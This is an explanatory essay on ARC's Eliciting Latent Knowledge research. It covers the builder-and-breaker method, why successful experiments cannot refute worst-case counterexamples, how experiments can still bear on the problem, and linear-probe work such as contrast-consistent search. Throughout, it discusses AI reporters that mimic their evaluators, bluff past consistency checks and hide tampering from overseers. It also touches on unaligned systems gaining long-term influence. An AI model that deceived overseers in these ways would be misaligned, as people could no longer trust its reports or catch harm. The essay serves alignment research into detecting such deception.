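If P is the probability that alignment goes well, the benefit of a little more progress is P(1 − P). This is 0.25 when P is 50%, but about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same effort does roughly 25 times as much good at 50%. Someone who expects alignment to go well should therefore work on worlds that are worse than expected, but not so bad that almost nothing would help. A commenter added that the choice also depends on how many other people are working on each kind of world and how tractable it is. The argument supports working on worst-case ELK only if the problem is hard but not hopeless.

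### The objection that the task is impossible

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, since any algorithm must go wrong under some conditions. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay made the objection more precisely. The "no free lunch" theorem implies, roughly, that no learning method can predict well in every possible world, so worst-case assumptions usually make machine learning problems unsolvable. The commenter accepted some such assumptions but expected most to make alignment impossible too, and had more hope for assumptions grounded in experiments.

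Another participant replied that worst-case goals can be sensible if they are relative. Researchers can ask a learner to have low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best option available to it, rather than to predict well everywhere. ELK is similarly relative because the reporter has to share only what the predictor knows. In a world that nobody could predict, it may have nothing to report. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether worst-case ELK is possible.

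Christiano replied that researchers can often solve theoretical problems of this kind or learn why they can't be solved. He put the chance of solving worst-case ELK at about even. Christiano and colleagues also expect the work to be useful even if they fail. Experimenters would have a better idea of what to measure, because they would know where the best strategies fail. Researchers would have other strategies ready if an existing method started to fail. They would also have a better idea of how far to trust methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other before a human judge.

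These benefits are a good reason to do theoretical work, but they don't show that the theory has to use ARC's strict rule, because theorists who allowed more assumptions could also produce warnings and backup strategies. The case for the strict rule has to rest on its speed and generality.

### The objection that real networks are messier

Christiano and colleagues maintain that a pure Bayes net predictor is plausible, though unlikely, and argue that a good reporter should be able to handle one anyway. If a reporter can be honest about a complicated predictor, it would be odd for it to fail just because the predictor used a Bayes net.

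They also doubt that messiness would make honesty easier. Christiano hadn't seen any alignment method that relied on complexity itself to work. He argued that a larger and messier model is more likely to contain some part that people can understand, but less likely to consist entirely of such parts. For ELK, what matters is whichever part holds the information about the theft.

Their expectation that a good reporter would pass the simple test is the weaker part of this reply. A method could depend on a regularity of trained networks that is unrelated to complexity. For example, a linear probe works only if the network represents the relevant fact along a direction in its activations. If future networks reliably did this, the probe could be useful even though a breaker can easily describe a predictor that stores the fact differently. ARC would answer that nobody yet has good reason to expect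 the regularity to last, and whether it will is partly an empirical question.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that messiness may affect when a method fails. In their deliberately simple illustration, a method that fails once a Bayes net has 10⁹ parameters might work for a messy AI system until it has 10¹², because most of those parameters don't belong to a single model of the world. A method that keeps working for systems a thousand times larger still fails under ARC's rule, but it could be very valuable to people who only need it to work until they find something better.

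Christiano and colleagues plan to deal with messier systems after the simple ones, and they expect experiments to play a part in that.

### The objection that the hard case may never arise

A practical developer might say that she doesn't need a guarantee against cases that never happen. Christiano and colleagues respond by asking what she is relying on. They think most optimists believe one of two things. Some think ELK will be easy, for instance because a reporter trained on easy questions will also be honest about hard ones. Others think it will be hard only for superintelligent systems, and that people can first reach a safer position by using weaker systems trained on tasks that people can break into understandable pieces.

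Either belief could be true, but Christiano and colleagues want a solution that still works if both are false, particularly if AI progress is fast or governments and companies fail to coordinate. They haven't met anyone who expects ELK to be a serious practical problem and is happy to leave it unsolved.

The developer could also decide not to build anything like the SmartVault. But Christiano and colleagues worry that systems that choose plans people can't understand, based on predicted results, may be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build one despite the risk. They therefore want an honest system to cost little more to train and run than a dishonest one.

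This makes worst-case research a form of insurance. Its value depends on how likely the two optimistic beliefs are to be wrong, and on what else the researchers could have done with their time. Christiano and colleagues give no estimate that would settle whether the research is worthwhile for someone who is confident in one of those beliefs.

### Are models still too weak?

Models have improved since 2021, when the premise was that they were too weak for useful experiments, but not everyone thinks the hard problem has arrived. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger (2025) argued that people could still understand what current models were doing by reading their transcripts. Reviewers needed a model's help with some transcripts, but he attributed this to the transcripts' length, not to anything beyond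 human understanding. He proposed studying the harder problems early with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault they know how to detect.

The evidence from research mathematics is less reassuring. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the research organisation corrected 135 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog and so a weaker source, reported that scores rose across the board and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved about 88% of the hardest tier. Scores may have risen partly because the old answer key had marked correct answers wrong, though removing faulty problems could also raise scores.

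Models can also attempt problems that have no answer key. Epoch AI's later benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős*, contains 68 open problems. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of them now have solutions, though this count includes any that people found without AI. Epoch AI explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that checking ordinary written proofs takes a lot of work, so the benchmark uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. If the problem is stated correctly in Lean, a person can trust the result without following the argument.

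These results weaken the claim that researchers must wait for stronger models to study a gap between what a model can work out and what its evaluators know, because they can already study one in parts of mathematics. The results are much weaker evidence that they can study the difficulty ARC concentrates on. FrontierMath questions use concepts that mathematicians understand, and the answers are often whole numbers. A model can solve them without representing the world in terms that people would struggle to translate. Epoch AI could also find and correct the errors, whereas the owner of the SmartVault may never learn that the diamond has gone.

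The change also affects ARC's arguments unequally. Two of them, that ideas can be rejected quickly on paper and that a narrower search is valuable, don't depend on how weak models are. If models are starting to surpass their evaluators, the worry about having too little time grows, which favours both having strategies ready and starting experiments now. But working on paper may lose some of its speed advantage if AI agents can write the code and run the experiments themselves.

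If researchers hand the whole problem to AI agents, the agents' work may include arguments that people cannot evaluate, according to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Christiano and colleagues had already argued that doing more of the research in advance would better prepare people to delegate the rest to AI systems that need close supervision.

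## The argument that no successful experiment can count

If AI agents make experiments cheap, a builder who has lost a round on paper can easily try the strategy on a real network anyway. Suppose she trains a reporter with the baseline strategy, asks it a thousand questions whose answers she can check, and finds that it gets them all right. She might offer this as a reply to the breaker. Under ARC's rules it isn't one, for the following reasons:

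1. A strategy solves worst-case ELK only if it yields an honest reporter for every plausible predictor.
2. An experiment trains reporters for one predictor, or for a few.
3. Success with those predictors doesn't show that the strategy would succeed with the rest.
4. The breaker needs only one plausible predictor for which the strategy could produce a dishonest reporter.
5. Therefore no successful experiment refutes a counterexample.

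The first premise is just how Christiano and colleagues define the goal. Writing that goal out exactly helps with the other premises, which need more care.

### The claim and its quantifiers

Let W be the set of plausible worlds, each of which includes an account of how the predictor reasons. For a training strategy θ and a world w, let R(θ, w) be the set of reporters that training could credibly produce there. Let H(r, w) mean that reporter r is honest in world w, so that it never gives an answer when the predictor clearly knows a better one. Worst-case ELK has a solution if

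∃θ ∀w ∈ W ∀r ∈ R(θ, w): H(r, w)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In words, there is one training strategy that, in every plausible world, can produce only honest reporters. The formula leaves out ARC's further condition that honesty should add little overhead.

The builder has to name a strategy before the breaker picks the world. If the order were reversed, the builder could use a different strategy in each world, which is much easier. For instance, if she knew that a certain predictor kept the diamond's location in one neuron, she could just read that neuron. An experimenter who adjusts her method until it works on the network in front of her has shown something closer to the easier claim, that for each world there is some strategy that works.

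To defeat a particular strategy θ, the breaker has to establish that

∃w ∈ W ∃r ∈ R(θ, w): not H(r, w)

The breaker's counterexample is a pair (w, r), a world and a dishonest reporter. The experimenter's best possible result is H(r₀, w₀), meaning that one reporter was honest about one predictor. A dishonest reporter r₁ could still exist in some other world w₁, so this result can't refute the breaker's claim.

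She hasn't even fully established H(r₀, w₀). She could check the answers to all thousand of her questions, and a human simulator would have answered those correctly too. Training is also partly random, so a single run gives her one member of R(θ, w₀), and a second run might give her a worse one. The premise that an experiment covers only a few predictors therefore overstates what she has shown.

Nor does it help the builder to say that the failure has never happened, because the breaker never claimed that it had.

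The fifth step holds only for successes with predictors other than the breaker's. The experimenter might build the breaker's test case, with a predictor that reasons as the breaker described, and train many reporters on it. If every one turned out to be a direct translator, that would cast doubt on whether the bad reporter belongs in R(θ, w).

### Sampled cases and chosen cases

The premise that success doesn't carry over to untested predictors may seem too strict, since people generalise from samples all the time. A factory inspector who tests 300 randomly chosen lamps and finds no faults has learned a good deal about the batch. If a share p of the lamps were faulty, the chance of this result would be

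(1 − p)³⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than one lamp in a hundred is faulty. In general, n successes and no failures support a limit of roughly 3/n on the failure rate.

Suppose a builder tries her strategy on 300 networks and it works every time. Even if these were a random sample of all the predictors people will ever train, she could only conclude that the strategy fails on fewer than about 1% of them, whereas worst-case ELK allows no failures. The sample also isn't random, because it includes only networks that people can train today and so excludes the stronger predictors that worry ARC.

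The inference gets worse when an opponent chooses the cases. Suppose the strategy fails for one predictor in a million. A random sample of 300 would miss the failure about 99.97% of the time, but the breaker studies the strategy, works out what it relies on, and looks for a world where that is missing. When the builder proposed a complexity penalty, she was relying on the direct translator being the simpler reporter, so the breaker described a predictor so large that the direct translator was no longer simpler. A record of successes is evidence about the failure rate, but the breaker's chance of finding an exception depends very little on that rate.

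In ARC's method, an opponent picks the predictor to make the builder's strategy fail, but no one will pick real predictors that way. Someone who wants to know how the strategy will do on next year's model is asking about likely cases, and the 300 successes may be quite informative about that.

### What makes people trust a cipher

Cryptographers face real opponents who choose the case, and they give little credit to successes. In a *Crypto-Gram* memo to amateur designers of ciphers (methods for encrypting messages), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) warned that anyone can create a cipher that he himself can't break. The hard part is to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and the only way he knew to establish this was to have the best cryptographers spend those years on it. He added that statistical tests, which check for patterns in the encrypted output, don't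 mean very much.

The same newsletter reviewed RapidRemote, a program for remotely controlling an office computer. Its makers advertised "layers of sophisticated security features", but even with encryption switched on, an eavesdropper had to try only 256 values to read the traffic. The program could have connected users to their offices thousands of times without any of them noticing this weakness. Similarly, an ELK experiment in which nobody tries to make the reporter fail can succeed without revealing the reporter's flaws.

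Schneier's team spent over 1,000 hours analysing its cipher Twofish and broke simplified versions of it. He thought the cipher's strength came from this analysis and that anyone could have come up with the design. He also repeated a friend's story about an amateur whose cipher the friend kept breaking. Each time, the amateur patched the hole and came back. Eventually the friend laid out three envelopes, each containing a different attack, and told him to read one and not return until he had discovered the other two. The amateur had only patched attacks he had already seen, so he learned nothing about the next one.

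People trust a well-regarded cipher because skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed, even though nobody has proved it safe. ARC's method is similar, except that a cryptographer can demonstrate an attack by decrypting a message, whereas most of the breaker's counterexamples remain arguments. Christiano also has doubts about the analogy. When a commenter asked why cryptography didn't make him more pessimistic about alignment, he answered that alignment seems to be more about not creating an adversary in the first place, and that he wasn't sure the two games behave the same way.

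### The presence of bugs and their absence

A well-known programmers' saying about successful tests comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, originally dated August 1969, Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show their ...". Two months later, at a NATO conference in Rome, he said more briefly, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (Buxton and Randell, 1970, *Software Engineering Techniques*). He spoke just after Alan Perlis, who believed that properly chosen test cases could settle whether a program works, and that the real problem was finding them.

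Dijkstra explained his reasons in an undated lecture, *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. At 2¹⁴ multiplications per second, trying them all would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 30,000 years. Any sample people could test would miss whole classes of critical cases.

Dijkstra also considered the objection that the machine will perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, so only that fraction has to be right. He answered that programmers write in terms of variables, not particular numbers, and can do this only if the multiplier would get any product right. A developer is in a similar position if she wants to apply an ELK strategy to each new model without first working out how that model reasons. She will train only a few models, but she doesn't know in advance what they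 will be like inside.

Dijkstra's saying isn't literally true. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra knew a function can be proved correct by trying every input, if there are finitely many. This doesn't help with predictors, because a network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. Training could reach only some of these, but nobody could test a noticeable share of them.

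Dijkstra's remedy was to study the mechanism's structure. Someone who understands it may be able to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too, so a few tests are enough. Perlis's proposal also needs an argument like this, to show that the chosen test cases are the right ones. For ELK, the argument would have to show that success on the tested predictors implies success on every plausible predictor. A builder who had such an argument could use experiments to support a general claim, though most of the support would come from the argument.

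Christiano and colleagues have so far found failures easier to generalise. They considered several simple test cases besides the Bayes net and found similar counterexamples in all of them.

### ARC's own rule for accepting a strategy

The builder can reasonably reply that ARC doesn't ask for proof either. Christiano and colleagues are looking for a strategy for which they can't think of any counterexamples, "despite trying hard", which is a weaker requirement than having no counterexamples. Christiano has also said that he doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. The best he hopes for is some convincing arguments and some years in which people look for a plausible failure story and don't find one.

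ARC would therefore infer that a strategy is probably sound because nobody has found a counterexample. The experimenter wants to draw the same conclusion because the strategy hasn't failed on any network tested. Both inferences are inductive, since they use a finite record without failures to support a claim about every plausible world. ARC therefore can't dismiss the experimenter's inference just because it is inductive.

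What it can say is that a failed search is better evidence than a successful experiment. Let F be the claim that the strategy has a counterexample. By Bayes' rule,

odds of F afterwards = odds of F before × P(evidence | F) / P(evidence | not F)

As an invented example, suppose F starts with a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and that a year's work by good breakers would find a counterexample 80% of the time if one existed. If they find nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.2, giving 1.8 to 1, and the probability of F falls to about 64%. An unsuccessful search can therefore be substantial evidence against F.

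If a strategy has a flaw that appears only when the predictor understands something that people don't, it will pass every test on questions that people can check, just as a sound strategy would. The two probabilities in the formula are then equal, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 no matter how many tests the strategy passes.

Some flaws are less well hidden. If a flaw would show up in 5% of the networks that the experimenter tests, each success multiplies the odds that the flaw exists by 0.95. Twenty independent successes would reduce those odds to about 3.2 to 1, a probability of roughly 76%. The two kinds of evidence therefore differ in degree, and how much they differ depends on how likely each test was to expose the flaw if there was one.

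The 80% figure for the breakers is also questionable. Christiano and colleagues say the game plays a role for them like that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. But the breakers could all overlook the same kind of predictor, just as an experimenter can't test a kind that nobody has built. If the failure stories ever run out, Christiano plans to try to explain why nobody can find one, which might produce a strong argument for safety. If it didn't, he would keep working on both sides of the game but give higher priority to applied work.

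### How far the argument reaches

While a counterexample stands, the builder can't answer it by pointing to other networks on which the strategy worked, even if she is right that the breaker's world is very improbable, because those successes are compatible with the counterexample. This reasoning doesn't depend on distrust of inductive evidence. Once every known counterexample has been answered, the question is whether others exist, and successful experiments can then be evidence of the same general kind that ARC accepts, though often much weaker.

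Experiments can still matter to worst-case ELK. The argument's premises concern only successes, and a real network on which the strategy produced a dishonest reporter would be a plausible case in which it fails. The argument also takes the set W as given, although W depends on what people know about the world, which experiments can change. It doesn't address how likely the strategy is to work on the next model, which a developer may care about more than whether it works for every predictor a breaker could describe.

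## Ways an experiment can enter the game

An experiment can affect ARC's game without proving that a strategy always works. It can produce a real failure, show that a test case is impossible, support an assumption, measure a quantity that a strategy depends on, or expose a fault in an algorithm that looked finished.

### Producing a real failure

The breaker normally has to argue that a test case is plausible. If an experimenter trains a reporter on a real network and the reporter answers dishonestly, no such argument is needed, because anything that has happened is consistent with itself and with the facts. One such result defeats the strategy, just as a counterexample on paper would.

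ARC's other conditions still apply, and the hardest to establish is that the model knew better.

Christiano proposed a way around this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). Suppose a language model has learned to predict text in English and French, and its developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. Supervisors who don't speak French can check its answers about grammar with a textbook and about definitions with a dictionary, but they can't check its answers about tone. The model must know something about tone, because it uses connotations to predict the next word. The experimenters train it on the categories they can check, then test whether it also answers honestly about tone.

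| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Model gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Unknown |

Supervisors can train for plausible answers in every column because they know what a sensible answer looks like. If they ask whether an author is angry or sad and the model translates a single word instead, they can penalize that answer. After this training, the model must answer questions about tone either truthfully or with a convincing bluff. Bilingual speakers then fill in the unknown cell.

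Christiano suggests comparing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one not, so that differences in difficulty between categories don't distort the result. If only the trained model answers well, the other probably failed to report something it knew. But the extra training might have taught the first model something new about tone, so the experimenters would have to check for that.

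A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* worried that training for plausibility would mask the problem without fixing its cause, because the answers might become much more plausible but only somewhat more correct. The bilingual speakers in the experiment would notice this, but nobody could in the situation that worries ARC.

Christiano expected GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to fail through ordinary errors of generalisation rather than by learning to tell people what they want to hear, though he thought the second kind of failure would eventually become a severe problem. Either kind would defeat the strategy that the experimenters tried, but more data or longer training might fix an ordinary failure. An experiment defeats only the version of a strategy that somebody ran, whereas a breaker's argument can defeat a whole family of strategies. Critics of contrast-consistent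 search, a method of training probes without labelled answers, claim to have shown it failing on real models.

### Showing that a test case is impossible

The builder can also win a round by showing that the breaker's world contradicts itself or a known fact. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced its contest in early 2022, made this an explicit option. It listed features of a world that together defeated every strategy ARC knew of. A new proposal had to work in a world with all of them, or include an argument that some were impossible or inconsistent with each other. The list included these features:

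- The predictor's Bayes net can be arbitrarily large, and one human concept can depend on a fixed fraction of it.
- This enormous net can nevertheless have a short description, simpler than the human model of the world.
- The human simulator can reason well enough, at little cost, to match the direct translator on any question that people think of asking.
- The predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out what is true.
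- Some plans lead to tampering that no later action would reveal, and these plans have nothing recognisable in common with plans whose tampering people can detect.

The first two features can both hold, as in the Game of Life, where three short rules govern a grid of any size. A theorist can settle that on paper. An experiment might be more useful against the last feature. Suppose an experimenter studies 10,000 attacks on real camera systems and finds that every attack people missed begins with the same steps as some attack they caught. She has shown that the breaker's kind of attack is rare, if it happens at all. Under ARC's rules, a test case doesn't have to be likely, so the breaker can keep this one. To remove it, she would need a reason why every undetectable attack must begin with the same steps as a detectable one.

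Experiments can give the builder reason to reject a breaker's story when they support a general law. For example, the builder could reject a story that needed a signal to travel faster than light, even though nobody has timed every signal. In the round on computation time, the builder relied on encrypted messages being infeasible to read, and the evidence for that is a long record of failed attacks.

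Experience also limits which reporters the breaker may use. ARC can exclude the "banana" reporter only because people know from experience how ordinary training behaves. The breaker often assumes that a model will choose whatever output minimises its training loss. ARC allows the builder to reply that a model wouldn't realistically learn to do this, for example because regularisation disfavours it. An experimenter could strengthen that reply by showing why training disfavours the bad reporter, and that the reason still applies as networks grow. A hundred training runs that did not produce the bad reporter would not rule out that the next one might.

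The atom-by-atom story also collapsed because it was impossible, but logic was enough to show that.

### Supporting an assumption

Often the evidence makes a claim about the world likely without making its denial impossible. The builder can then state the claim openly as an assumption and offer a guarantee that depends on it. Write A for the assumption and W_A for the plausible worlds in which A is true. A strategy θ has a conditional guarantee if

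∀w ∈ W_A ∀r ∈ R(θ, w): H(r, w)

This is the earlier definition of success with a smaller set of worlds. The breaker may no longer use a world in which A is false, but may still attack A itself. If the guarantee is correct, then

P(the strategy yields an honest reporter) ≥ P(A)

P(A) is only a lower limit on the probability that the strategy works, because the strategy might also work in some worlds where A is false. If experiments raise P(A) from 60% to 90%, they raise that limit by the same amount, though they add nothing to the proof. ARC's rules exclude evidence about likelihood from the game, but such evidence can still affect how much anyone should rely on the game's outcome.

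Christiano allows this step in his own method. When every strategy he can think of looks doomed, he goes back over the failure stories and may add an assumption that he thinks makes alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it.

His example is an assumption he set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from an argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. In such a game, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

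Christiano's assumption is roughly that whatever strategy an unaligned AI system could use to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount. The people's influence must also be flexible, so that they can decide later what to do with it.

The assumption rules out failure stories in which an alignment method works and people have AI systems as capable as anyone else's, but unaligned systems take control through a route to power that people's systems can't copy. Such stories therefore don't count against the method. The assumption doesn't help with the hidden theft, where the problem is that the owner's own reporter is dishonest.

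One commenter objected that people make mistakes about their long-term interests, so an AI system that respected those mistakes would do worse than a rival that pursued its goals without such limits. Christiano answered that the system should follow what people would prefer on reflection, and that it would know as much as its rivals about which resources are useful. But he shared the worry that people might not understand or care about the long-term future.

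An experimenter could test a small part of this assumption by giving two groups of AI agents equal resources in a simulated economy and requiring one group to act as its human owners would want on reflection. If that group repeatedly fell far behind, the assumption would look doubtful. If it kept up, the result would support the assumption in that economy, but there are many more ways to gain power in the real world.

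#### An assumption about what training produces

A builder working on ELK needs an assumption about what gradient descent learns. One candidate is the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. An abstraction here is a relatively short summary that keeps the information useful for prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which disputes the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that some abstractions are natural because a wide variety of thinking systems should converge on them.

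*What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* applies the idea of natural abstractions to the SmartVault. If the objects people recognise are natural abstractions, a researcher could find concepts people understand by looking for such abstractions inside the predictor. The predictor might then have its own compact representation of the diamond, and the translation from its model to a human's could stay short.

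This could repair the complexity penalty. In the earlier example, the human simulator scored 10 for complexity and the direct translator up to 20. Suppose the builder could assume that the translator never scores above 5, however large the predictor becomes. The penalty would then favour the translator over that simulator in every remaining world, and the breaker would have to find a different bad reporter.

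Experimenters could test the assumption by training predictors of increasing size in an environment where they already know the facts, then measuring how complex a translator must be to recover each fact. If the complexity stayed flat as the predictors grew, this would support the assumption, and if it rose, the breaker's test case would look more realistic. Language models are a poor place to start because they learn from text that people wrote, so human concepts are already in the data. A predictor trained only on camera footage would be a harder test.

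The hypothesis is far from settled. *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* describes the framework as still under development, though with some powerful theorems. Wentworth has elsewhere put at least 85% probability on the things people care about being natural abstractions. Even if he is right, the breaker can use the remaining possibilities in the unconditional game. An ELK strategy based on the hypothesis also wouldn't necessarily have an 85% chance of working, because its guarantee might need the stronger claim that translators stay below a particular complexity.

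### Measuring what a strategy needs

An experimenter can check some of ARC's requirements without knowing whether the system's answers are honest. Christiano and colleagues include three such requirements in their precise statement of the problem: the honest system must use a similar amount of computation in training, run in similar time, and do its original job about as well when nobody asks it a question.

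Christiano expects most alignment schemes to depend on quantities that someone has to estimate by experiment. For example, a scheme might require models to represent certain human preferences "easily enough". He considers this requirement unusually easy to check, because if a 2021 model can do a task, later models probably can too.

Costs are harder to extrapolate. Let k be the cost of training the honest system divided by the cost of training an ordinary one. Suppose k is 1.1 for a model with a billion parameters and 1.2 for one with ten billion. If k rises by 0.1 with each tenfold increase, it will be 1.5 at ten trillion parameters. If instead the excess over 1 doubles each time, k will be 2.6. The two measurements fit both patterns, so the experimenters would have to test larger models to distinguish them. Christiano said he would be thrilled if a scheme came to depend on well-defined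 quantities whose growth researchers could study in this way.

It also matters which part of the system needs more compute. One commenter on ARC's work guessed that training a reporter might take about 10% as much compute as training the predictor. If the predictor takes 100 units and the reporter 10, doubling the reporter's compute raises the total from 110 to 120, while doubling the predictor's by forcing it to reason in human concepts would raise the total to 210. A fairly inefficient way of training the reporter might therefore be practical, while a small change to how the predictor learns could take too much compute.

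The breaker's objection to teaching people everything the predictor knows also depends on a cost that someone could measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They think that training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does could plausibly cost much more than training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold.

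Experimenters could measure this difference for proteins whose folding biologists already understand. If explanation still took few resources as the proteins got harder, a builder could more reasonably assume that human understanding can keep up. The builder would still have to state this assumption, because the breaker could describe a world where explanation takes many resources.

The translation experiment can also measure how far honesty generalizes. Christiano suggests training on sentences at school reading levels and testing at college level, or training on fiction and news and testing on informal dialogue, instead of holding out tone. He is most interested in experiments with three to five categories instead of a thousand, because the case that matters has only a few large jumps, from questions people can answer quickly, to questions that need careful thought, to questions people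 never get right.

Translation may make the jump look easier than it is, however. A language model's training text contains many honest answers about French sentences and few attempts to bluff about them. Christiano therefore suggests also trying models that play Go or the computer game StarCraft, and asking them to explain their games. A model that had seen no text about its game would have few human answers to copy.

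### Testing a finished algorithm

If a precise algorithm survives the paper game, Christiano would implement it and see how it works. He describes this as in some sense the last step in making the algorithm precise. Implementation requires writing and debugging the code, collecting the data and adapting the idealised method to the messier way developers actually train models.

These tests might reveal a failure that nobody had imagined, but Christiano thinks researchers are more likely to find places where reality doesn't quite match their theoretical picture. They will then have to check whether these mismatches could cause a failure. For example, a strategy might rely on the direct translator being faster than the simulator, but on real hardware the translator might spend most of its time collecting activations from different layers. Training might still produce an honest reporter, but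 the argument for expecting one would need repair.

No ELK strategy had reached this stage when ARC announced the prizes, because ARC could describe a way for every strategy it had considered to fail. Experiments on honesty have therefore tested partial methods. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) compared methods in a range of settings where models make statements they believe to be false. The best methods were fine-tuning on general anti-deception data and using prompts that encourage honesty.

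This helps a developer choose among existing techniques, but it doesn't address the theoretical argument. The breaker claims that a reporter can imitate its evaluators, whereas Wang and colleagues studied models that contradict their own beliefs. A better way to prevent such contradictions might not prevent the imitation. It is hard to find an experiment from 2025 or 2026 that led anyone to withdraw or repair a theoretical argument about honest reporting. An experiment relevant to the hidden theft would need a model that knows something its evaluators get wrong, and a training procedure that can't use the experimenters' private knowledge of the truth.

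### Paper first, with applied work alongside

ARC develops each strategy on paper, where rejecting ideas takes less effort, and wants to test it only once it looks sound.

Christiano thinks theoretical and applied work should happen in parallel, and doesn't recommend that the whole field wait. Teams need practice and a track record in making alignment methods work. Experiments may also reveal unexpected problems, or facts that make alignment easier, and it would be better to learn about these early. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight would arrive, in which case only empirical work would matter.

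### What ARC would do with a real system

Christiano and colleagues include an appendix on what they would try if someone gave them a powerful AI system and unrealistically little time to prepare. This plan is their best guess for a real system, and it relies on several ideas with known counterexamples.

Their main proposal is to train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training and then fails on harder cases has probably become something like a human simulator. So if one reporter raises an alarm that a person wouldn't have raised, the owner should take the alarm seriously, even if the other reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for being different from the others.

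Suppose each of m reporters has a probability q of noticing a hidden theft, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

With ten reporters and q at 20%, this is about 89%. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so if each reporter wrongly objects to 1% of harmless plans, the group will reject nearly 10% of them. Real reporters wouldn't be independent, because they would share a predictor and perhaps much of their training data. If all ten were human simulators, adding more human simulators would not help.

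The appendix therefore recommends varying both the penalties and the data. Besides the penalties for complexity and computation time, Christiano and colleagues would use several others:

- **Reading early parts of the predictor.** The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator has to wait for the predicted footage. Training can therefore charge a reporter for the computation behind every activation it reads.
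- **Depending on one particular predictor.** A direct translator is like a dictionary for one predictor and gives nonsense if someone rearranges that predictor's variables. The human simulator needs only the footage and actions, so it works with many predictors, and training can penalise this.
- **Consistency across situations.** Two plans may be almost identical, except that the tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case starts to look like a human simulator.

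Each of these faced a theoretical objection. A thief might first rig the camera so well that the predictor predicts that people will be fooled before it predicts whether he will take the diamond. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would then answer "safe" sooner than the direct translator answers. A bad reporter could also memorise what its own predictor looks like and give nonsense for any other. And it might learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply, though Christiano and colleagues consider that argument far from conclusive.

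In the worst-case game, the first two objections are enough to reject those penalties as they stand. In practice, a penalty may still make a bad reporter less likely, and if several are used at once, a mistake in one need not ruin every reporter. With many reporters, the designers can also try a penalty without worrying much that it accidentally favours the human simulator, because it would affect only some of them.

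Christiano and colleagues would collect labels from different labellers, who might make different mistakes, and add a small set of extremely careful labels. They would train some reporters on cautious data that avoids errors, and others on data designed to be as difficult as possible for a bad reporter. AI assistants would help people understand the hardest examples. The designers would also withhold some of the data from the predictor, so that it couldn't determine with certainty what its evaluators could detect.

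Christiano and colleagues thought this combination could plausibly work when the main difficulty is translating between the predictor's concepts and people's. They expected it would almost certainly fail for large enough models that contain learned optimisers, meaning that training has produced a model that searches for ways to achieve some goal. They were pessimistic about solving ELK for such models without further research, or at least without implementation work that nobody was yet ready to do at scale.

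## What probing experiments have found

Experiments so far have been much simpler than the plan by Christiano and colleagues. In most of them, researchers train a linear probe on a language model and test it on questions whose answers they already know. The result is positive if the probe's answers match the truth.

The main number from a probing experiment is easy to misread. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what the model knew and who supplied the labels, then work out whether a human simulator would have scored equally well and what the number measures.

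### A probe trained without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labellers' mistakes by doing without labels altogether and relying on logic instead. A clear-cut question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its answer, so a probe that detects truth should give the two answers probabilities that add up to one. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

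1. Write out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe on the results to minimise a loss that doesn't depend on the right answers.

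Let p⁺ be the probability the probe gives to the "yes" text being true, and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "no" text. The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. A probe could avoid that penalty by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Here are some invented outputs for the question about cats:

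| Probe's behaviour | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and fairly confident | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
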